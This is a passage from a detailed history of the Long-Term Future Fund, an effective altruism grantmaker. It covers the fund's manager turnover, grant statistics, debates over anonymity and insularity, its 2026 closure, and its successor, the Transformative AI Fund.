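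| Linchuan Zhang | From January 2022 | Permanent manager by mid-2023 |
| Clara Collier | Mid-2023 | Still reporting on grants in 2024 |
| Thomas Larsen, Matthew Gray, Lauro Langosco | Mid-2023 | |

The 2024 entries come from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). "Matthew Gray" is probably "Matthew Graves", who co-wrote the 2023 report. The list may well be incomplete, because the fund relied on payout reports to name its guests and published only one for the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023.

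The system worked as a trial for permanent managers at least twice. Hubinger's promotion also visibly changed who handled the money. He wrote up about $341,000 of the $982,469 that the fund granted in the period to July 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues attributed about $667,000 of the $2.08 million granted from August to December to him. Within a year of arriving as a guest, he was the main evaluator for about a third of the money, nearly all of which went to AI safety. His largest grant was $305,000 for a summer fellowship that paired people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors.

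Bergal's own cases were more varied. They included $200,000 towards a forecasting tournament on existential risks, $250,000 for a biology degree for a student who wanted to work on biological risks, and funding for a book on the history of longtermist thought. The commenter who worried about an AI-heavy team had a point, but Bergal's cases offset some of the imbalance. Managers' portfolios also depended on who applied and which cases Bergal assigned them.

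### Who left, and when

Bergal wrote that managers had generally left because they wanted to prioritize their other work. No exact departure date is public for three of them.

Gleave and Hubinger are last listed as authors on the report covering grants from August to December 2021. The fund posted it on 18 August 2022, by which time either may already have left. Neither was on the list of managers in mid-2023. In August 2023, Bergal wrote that Gleave had left "a while ago" and was now giving out money through Manifund, a platform that lets individuals choose grants with other people's money. Both men therefore left between the end of 2021 and the middle of 2023.

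Rebecca Kagan became a permanent manager after Bergal took over, probably in 2022, since the 2021 lists of authors don't include her. She was also a trustee of the American half of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed EA Funds. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and the board had to deal with the consequences. Kagan said this left her without enough time for the fund. She later resigned from the board too, over what Effective Ventures described as disagreements with its strategy and approach, but did not return to the LTFF.

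By mid-2023 the permanent managers were Bergal, Habryka, Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. Habryka was the last of the original five from 2018. The committee had appointed him and Bergal for two years, and both had now served longer than that.

### Applications at any time

In mid-2021, the fund replaced its three annual rounds with rolling applications, the biggest change Bergal pushed for. She credited Gooen with the idea. Other funders had deadlines or narrower interests, and Bergal believed that being open to anything at any time had brought the LTFF good projects that would have found no other funder.

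Around the same time, the fund stopped requiring grantees to accept a public report. Previously it had referred people who needed privacy to private donors, or occasionally made an anonymous grant. Bergal later stopped requiring managers to write detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. The fund published a searchable database of grants instead. She had hoped managers would keep writing about their grants voluntarily, but they mostly didn't, though she praised Zhang's post on the lessons he had learned.

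From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked that their grants, which totaled $1.41 million or 11 percent of what the managers recommended, not be publicly reported. Bergal saw a trade-off between making more good grants and helping the wider community learn from the fund's reasoning, and she still preferred making more good grants. Larks, the commenter who had questioned Vaughan's reasoning in 2017, pointed out a drawback she had missed. A foundation that makes a secret grant still knows where its own money went, but the LTFF's donors did not know where theirs went. That seems right, and it is a particular problem for a fund that depends on small donors' trust.

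Bergal gave figures for the growth in the fund's work. The rates and averages below follow from them.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 | 4.2 times |
| Grants | 34 | 263 | 7.7 times |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% | |
| Total granted | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million | 7 times |
| Mean grant | About $38,000 | About $35,000 | |

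The fund grew by making many more grants of roughly the same size. Applications account for only part of the increase. If the managers had still funded 16 percent of them, they would have made about 141 grants instead of 263. (The fund's own report for January 2022 to April 2023 gives a higher acceptance rate, 37 percent, perhaps because it leaves out applications that were undecided or withdrawn.)

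This was probably partly because money was easy to get for much of 2022. When it became scarce at the end of the year, the managers raised their standard and calculated that 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new one. That calculation assumes that they had scored applications consistently throughout, which would have been hard for a team whose members kept changing.

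Rolling applications added to the work, but the fund had already received record numbers of applications in its last two fixed rounds. The number kept growing afterwards, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

### "Solitary grantmaking machine"

Bergal thought the fund had done good overall and had no particular reason to believe its grants had got worse, but she was troubled by how it treated applicants. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people had waited a very long time. She apologised to applicants the fund had let down and changed the application form to warn people with deadlines to apply elsewhere too.

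She blamed the structure of the fund, and herself as the person most responsible for it. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on top of a main job and had no formal boss. Under the old system they could set aside a few busy weeks for each round, but now they had to work steadily and track a separate deadline for every applicant. The collapse of FTX brought more applications and made each decision harder, because less money was available and rejected applicants had fewer other places to seek funding.

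The chair was originally a manager who also assigned applications. By 2023 Bergal was also tracking deadlines and giving a second opinion on the many applications that only one manager had read. New managers needed more of her help than experienced ones, so every departure added to her work. There was also much less discussion. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and suspected this made the job less appealing.

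When most applications are each evaluated by one person, the choice of evaluator matters a great deal. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022) complained that the fund invited proposals to influence government policy but almost never funded them. The writer knew of five such groups that had applied without success, and had faced an hour of questions from Habryka about whether policy work was worth doing at all. Habryka called this account a caricature but said he was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work.

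Bergal replied that she chose the main evaluator for each application and had given Habryka almost no policy cases. She had assigned him to this applicant because she expected an unusually frank discussion to be useful. Habryka added that nearly all policy applicants asked for privacy and that the fund often passed the good ones to private donors, so its published grants understated its support for policy work. Still, weeatquince reported that the fund's staff had admitted to setting a higher bar for policy work, and nobody in the exchange denied it.

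### Money within a social circle

Kagan's criticism of the fund went further than Bergal's. In a comment under *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, she wrote that managers had very little time or support but a fair amount of power, so they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. She said effective altruists and members of the rationality community got funding easily, while managers were much more likely to miss promising strangers. New organisations with large budgets took too long to assess, so managers tended to fund individuals or rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. After FTX, she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision", which was why she had not come back.

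This is one former manager's impression, without figures on how outsiders' applications fared. But it fits the evidence from 2019, when managers funded friends and housemates, and the reasons EA Funds gave in 2021 for preferring candidates with large networks. Kagan's account also suggests that the fund made many small grants partly because that was what its busy managers had time for, though in 2020 they had presented their focus on individuals as a deliberate choice to fill a gap.

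Bergal wanted a full-time chair and managers with more time, even if they had less expertise, though she was doubtful about the second idea. In her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent applications or missed serious problems. She couldn't tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she had to read the whole application herself, which slowed everything down.

Joel Becker, who had received a grant from the fund in 2021, suggested training junior managers to spot possible harms and having a senior colleague check only the risky cases. A commenter from SoGive, another effective altruist grantmaker, said junior staff had handled much of its last programme well and senior people rarely overturned their rejections. Parikh replied that SoGive had dealt with about 26 applicants and the LTFF with about 1,000 in a year, and he doubted the method would scale. The LTFF had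 tried junior managers itself, with mixed results. Parikh was still keen to create more junior posts if there were enough people to manage them.

Bergal also admitted she was a poor recruiter, because she was not convinced that people doing good research should take time from it to evaluate grants. She planned to step down by the end of October 2023 and spend her remaining months hiring. She listed more radical options, including returning to fixed rounds or letting each manager give out money independently, but expected to leave any such change to her successor.

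## Caleb Parikh's leadership and the closure of the fund (2023–2026)

Bergal's departure was part of a wider separation between EA Funds and Open Philanthropy. By 2023 the two overlapped at almost every level. Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year. The chairs of the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund both worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel, one of the trustees who had chosen the managers in 2021. As a trustee of Effective Ventures, Zabel also regularly advised Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds.

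After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy was the main funder left for small longtermist projects, and its staff approached Parikh about making EA Funds more independent. In *EA Funds organizational update* (2023), Parikh hoped greater independence would bring in a wider range of views, make small projects less reliant on one funder and leave people freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Both chairs would step down, and a different trustee would take over Zabel's advisory role. EA Funds was also unlikely to let Open Philanthropy staff chair a fund again.

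Open Philanthropy had supplied 40 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022. In place of a fixed grant, it now offered $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million each for the LTFF and EAIF. Zabel wrote that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement, because it was meant to amplify the judgment of donors outside Open Philanthropy. Zhang and Parikh (2023) explained in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the match also eased the old worry that public donations would simply replace Open Philanthropy's own.

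Michael St Jules, a commenter, suggested a less flattering reading of the match. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its standard for longtermist grants so much that about half of its earlier ones would have failed, and the match might be a parting gift to a fund that no longer met that standard. The two readings are compatible, since a foundation can want an independent fund to exist and still prefer to spend its own money elsewhere.

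The managers wanted $6.2 million for the next six months but expected only $2.1 million, even with the match. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 would be in November. One donor doubted this, since the fund could pay half of each stipend at once and the rest when the usual December donations arrived. The appeal still worked, and the LTFF had used up its whole match by 21 December. By then the Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of its match.

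### The search for a chair

A reader of Parikh's update asked whether it would be wiser to find new chairs before the old ones left. Bergal was still chair at the end of August, but EA Funds did not advertise the job until 5 October, a few weeks before she planned to leave.

Unlike in 2021, anyone could apply to be chair. In *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, Zhang, Parikh and Bergal (2023) offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year, starting with a three-month trial, and strongly preferred someone living in the San Francisco Bay Area. They expected to give about 30 candidates interviews and paid test tasks. Bergal had argued for a full-time chair because the work had outgrown a part-time job, but the new chair would also have to give the fund a strategy. The managers admitted to "significant strategic confusion". They disagreed about how longtermist the fund should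 be, whether to concentrate more on AI, how far to oppose the interests of the big AI companies, and whether independent research was a better use of money than established organisations.

Zhang said in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2023), a public Q&A, that the ideal chair would know a lot about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), be very reliable and have good general judgment. He ruled himself out, mainly because he doubted his own reliability, partly for health reasons. He also thought some of the fund's past problems came from Bergal's uncertainty about whether working on the fund was a better use of her time than working at Open Philanthropy.

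The managers had assessed a first batch of applications by 21 November, but the search seems to have ended without an appointment. Parikh had warned that good fund managers were hard to hire and that he expected difficulty replacing the chairs. He took over himself, probably around the end of October 2023. An undated description of the Long-Term Future Fund from this period calls him its temporary manager and mentions the search. In the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues listed him as "fund chair" in one place and "interim" chair in another, and said the fund had stopped considering applicants for the job. Parikh was still in charge when the fund closed, almost three years after Bergal had planned to leave.

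### Who the managers were

The table below draws on Zhang and Parikh's August 2023 list, the byline of the 2024 payout report and the EA Funds team page. The team page is undated, but its job titles fit 2024.

| Manager | Role | Main job | Known service in this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caleb Parikh | Permanent; chair from late 2023 | EA Funds | Until the closure |
| Oliver Habryka | Permanent | Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | Until the closure |
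| Linchuan Zhang | Permanent | Rethink Priorities, then EA Funds | Until at least late 2024 |
| Daniel Eth | Guest, later "fund manager" | Self-employed, mainly on AI governance | 2023–2024 |
| Thomas Larsen | Guest, later "fund manager" | Center for AI Policy | 2023–2024 |
| Lauro Langosco | Guest, later "fund manager" | Doctoral student in AI safety, Cambridge | 2023–2024 |
| Lawrence Chan | Guest, later "fund manager" | ARC Evals, then METR, testing AI models for dangerous abilities | 2023–2024 |
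| Clara Collier | Guest, later "fund manager" | Editor of the magazine *Asterisk* | 2023–2024 |
| Eli Lifland | Guest | Sage | 2024 |

The change of title from guest to "fund manager" may not mean much, since Zhang still called Chan a part-time guest in 2024. Larsen later moved to the AI Futures Project, according to a Manifund profile. The August 2026 closing notice names only Parikh and Habryka, so it is unclear which others were still serving by then.

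The team page listed Catherine Low and Nicole Ross of CEA, Jonas Vollmer (who had moved to the Atlas Fellowship), and Bergal as advisors. Bergal was working at Open Philanthropy and no longer decided grants.

Most of these people worked on AI. The fund had recruited Langosco and Chan to judge technical alignment research, and Collier for her knowledge of communications and longtermism in general. Zhang and Parikh admitted that nobody on the team was a technical expert in biosecurity, a gap that a commenter had worried about in 2021.

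The managers were also still very short of time. Habryka estimated in the question session that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight. Zhang then joined EA Funds full-time, mainly to work on the LTFF. The other managers volunteered about ten hours a month, according to undated notes by Austin, of the funding platform Manifund.

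### What they funded

Zhang and colleagues reported that the managers paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants in the eleven months to March 2024. The average grant was about $38,000, much the same as under Bergal. The total came to less than $500,000 a month, although in 2023 the managers had thought they could spend $1 million a month well. They approved 19 percent of applications, compared with 30 percent in the year to March 2023, based on Bergal's figures.

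Nearly 90 percent of the money went to AI, judging by the purposes of the roughly $5 million in grants that the fund described publicly. Biosecurity received about $166,000, three-quarters of it in one anonymous grant. Projects in the rationality community received about $225,000, including $140,000 for a coordinator of meetups worldwide.

Many of the AI grants paid for a few months' work by people who had just finished MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. A popular subject was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. The largest grant, $275,000 to an anonymous recipient, funded a platform for this research. Apart Research received $272,800 to find and train people through short research events and fellowships, and the independent researcher John Wentworth received $200,000 for a year's work on alignment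 theory.

The managers had raised their standard for grants at the end of 2022, and they raised it several more times in 2023 as the fund's own cash ran low. It peaked around September. The matched donations then let them return to roughly the standard of early 2023, except for interpretability. They became somewhat stricter there because other funders and employers had taken an interest in the field, partly thanks to work by the fund's own grantees.

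A reader asked why so little of the money went to policy. The fund replied that it received few policy applications and that its association with effective altruism made policy grants hard to publicise. It also thought that many applicants would do better to join an existing policy organisation. As in 2022, outsiders could not check how much policy work the fund supported or passed on to others.

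One grant shows how much could depend on a single manager. Alignment Ecosystem Development asked for $99,330 to maintain websites and other infrastructure for people interested in AI safety. The main evaluator strongly supported the application. Two others who examined it closely were not convinced that it met the fund's standard, and worried that the group had too many projects and might give newcomers a poor impression of the field. The managers voted to approve it. Zhang explained that the fund leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because a grant that nobody minds is less likely to be a great success. That is reasonable for a fund looking for rare successes, though the two other evaluators in this case were unconvinced, which is not quite the same as neutral.

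Donors still could not see where much of their money went. In this period 25 grantees asked the fund to withhold their names, and 13 more asked it to publish nothing. Together they received $1.32 million, about a quarter of the total. By then Zhang had turned slightly against anonymous grants. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because they found a public funder a nuisance, but at least one colleague disagreed.

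### From too little money to too little time

In late 2024 Zhang argued publicly for keeping the fund going. He said that most major funders did not make small grants, and that many accepted applications only at certain times or avoided anything controversial. AI companies were also paying for a large share of technical safety research, and researchers who hoped to work for them might hesitate to criticise them. He wanted the LTFF to be a small counterweight.

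Zhang also said that the fund was making fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers, because BlueDot Impact's courses and MATS now helped many beginners. It preferred people changing direction in mid-career and people with enough training to do useful research straight away. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund.

He thought all this would take well over $1 million a year, since $1 million paid for only about ten people. He also recalled serious talk of closing the LTFF in January 2022 because another organisation was expected to take over its work. Many of the proposed replacements had never appeared.

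A year later the fund may have been making fewer grants than Zhang's minimum would have paid for. In December 2025 a reader, Ryan Carey, responded to the old advertisement for a chair by asking whether the fund had given up on hiring one, and whether it had really granted only $750,000 in 2025, as its website suggested. That figure could be too low, because the public database omits some private grants and may lag behind. But when the fund closed in August 2026 it still had about $3.7 million, almost five years' worth of grants at that rate. The fund had been desperate for money in 2023, but by the end its managers' time was probably scarcer than money.

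The fund's legal position had also changed. In 2023 Zhang had complained that belonging to Effective Ventures brought EA Funds most of the drawbacks of a large organisation and few of the benefits. For example, Effective Ventures' lawyers reviewed his more important posts. By 2024 EA Funds was preparing to leave Effective Ventures. Parikh and two colleagues from CEA announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds and CEA would leave as a single organisation, called CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025. The merger returned EA Funds to the charity that had created it, from which it had separated in 2020.

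### The closure

Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026. His post and the announcement of a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, both appeared at 8:58 UTC, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). He and the other managers had decided to step back, and they thought it right to close the fund too because they believed donors had trusted them personally to use the money as intended.

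In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gave several reasons for the closure and said that the other managers might not share all of them. Other funders now ran large programmes for technical AI safety, policy and career changes, which had been the LTFF's main work. Employees of AI companies were also expected to give away billions of dollars. Parikh thought the field most needed people who could notice important ideas that others underrated and act on them quickly. He considered this a bigger bottleneck than evaluators' hours, though many people had concluded that the field needed more grantmakers.

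He doubted that full-time grantmakers were well placed to do this, because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical research and so struggle to form their own confident views about overlooked ideas. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who did that kind of work for most of the week and made grants on the side. But Parikh conceded that full-time staff were much better at handling large numbers of small applications, which made up most of the LTFF's work. Slow replies had been the fund's most persistent failing.

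The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders could choose grants together.

Finally, the fund had friction with CEA. Most of its grants caused no trouble, but many of those that most excited Parikh were legally complicated or risky for CEA's reputation, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to political advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh had begun limiting himself to grants CEA could easily handle. He thought this tradeoff was reasonable for CEA but didn't want to make it himself.

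Parikh called this a matter of preference "rather than a problem the new fund inherits". That seems a little optimistic. The Transformative AI Fund also belongs to CEA and makes grants to individuals and for advocacy, so it will probably face many of the same difficulties unless CEA's procedures improve. Parikh understood that CEA was working on this.

Parikh decided against handing the LTFF and its name to the new team, though that would have been simpler, because he thought the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". New managers using the old name would start with a reputation, good or bad, that they had not earned. If they used a different name, donors and applicants would have to judge them on their own grants. The new team's scope was also somewhat narrower, since the LTFF had been open to any longtermist project, at least officially.

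### The remaining money

The managers divided the balance as follows.

| Share | Amount | Purpose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | About $2.8 million | Existing applicants and longtermist projects, largely through Lightcone Commons | The LTFF's managers |
| One-quarter | About $0.9 million | Seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund | The new team |

This let the outgoing managers choose most of the last grants without lowering their standard to use up the money. It also meant the new fund didn't have to raise money before making its first grants.

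Lightcone Commons uses a method called the S-Process, which earlier programmes had used to distribute more than $100 million. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Parikh expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million from funders including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The LTFF forwarded almost all the applications it had permission to share, and Parikh and Habryka planned to take part in the round.

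Habryka was therefore both a manager of the fund sending the money and the founder of the platform receiving it. Lightcone waived its 5 percent fee, which would have been at most about $140,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but thought the main problem was that a conflict of interest could also bias who got the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everybody recognised it.

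The objection seems right, and waiving fees does not answer it. The platform also stood to gain from having another funder in its first round. However, the managers had always funded people they knew, and donors who gave to the LTFF for its managers' judgment were at least still getting that judgment.

### A full-time successor

Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund full-time. He previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and co-founded Impact Academy, and before that he worked on AI in venture capital and finance. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026 after 16 years in the non-profit sector, is also on the team. At the launch, the team was hiring a programme officer to work with Lundin. Parikh became an advisor, as Beckstead had in 2018.

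*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* took the opposite view from Parikh about who should make grants. Its model was EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, whose success it credited mainly to Karolina Sarek becoming full-time head and hiring a strong team. The hope was that full-time staff would answer applicants quickly and reliably. The announcement also promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. The LTFF's part-time managers had struggled with both replies and reporting.

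The new team lacks the close knowledge of people like Chan and Langosco, who spent most of their week on the research they were judging. That may matter less if the new fund is mainly looking for founders. Lundin's team thinks that a lot of money is about to reach AI safety and that the field has too few organisations to use it. The fund usually gives $10,000 to $150,000 to somebody starting something new, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. For now, it supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI.

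At least one important donor organisation has treated the new fund as unproven, as Parikh intended. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had been sending money to the LTFF through its own fund since 2023. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explained that the organisation's evaluation of the LTFF could not justify recommending a fund with a new team and a different scope. Donations it received before October 2026 could still go to the LTFF, whose managers planned a final round of grants late in the year. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have made some grants to assess.
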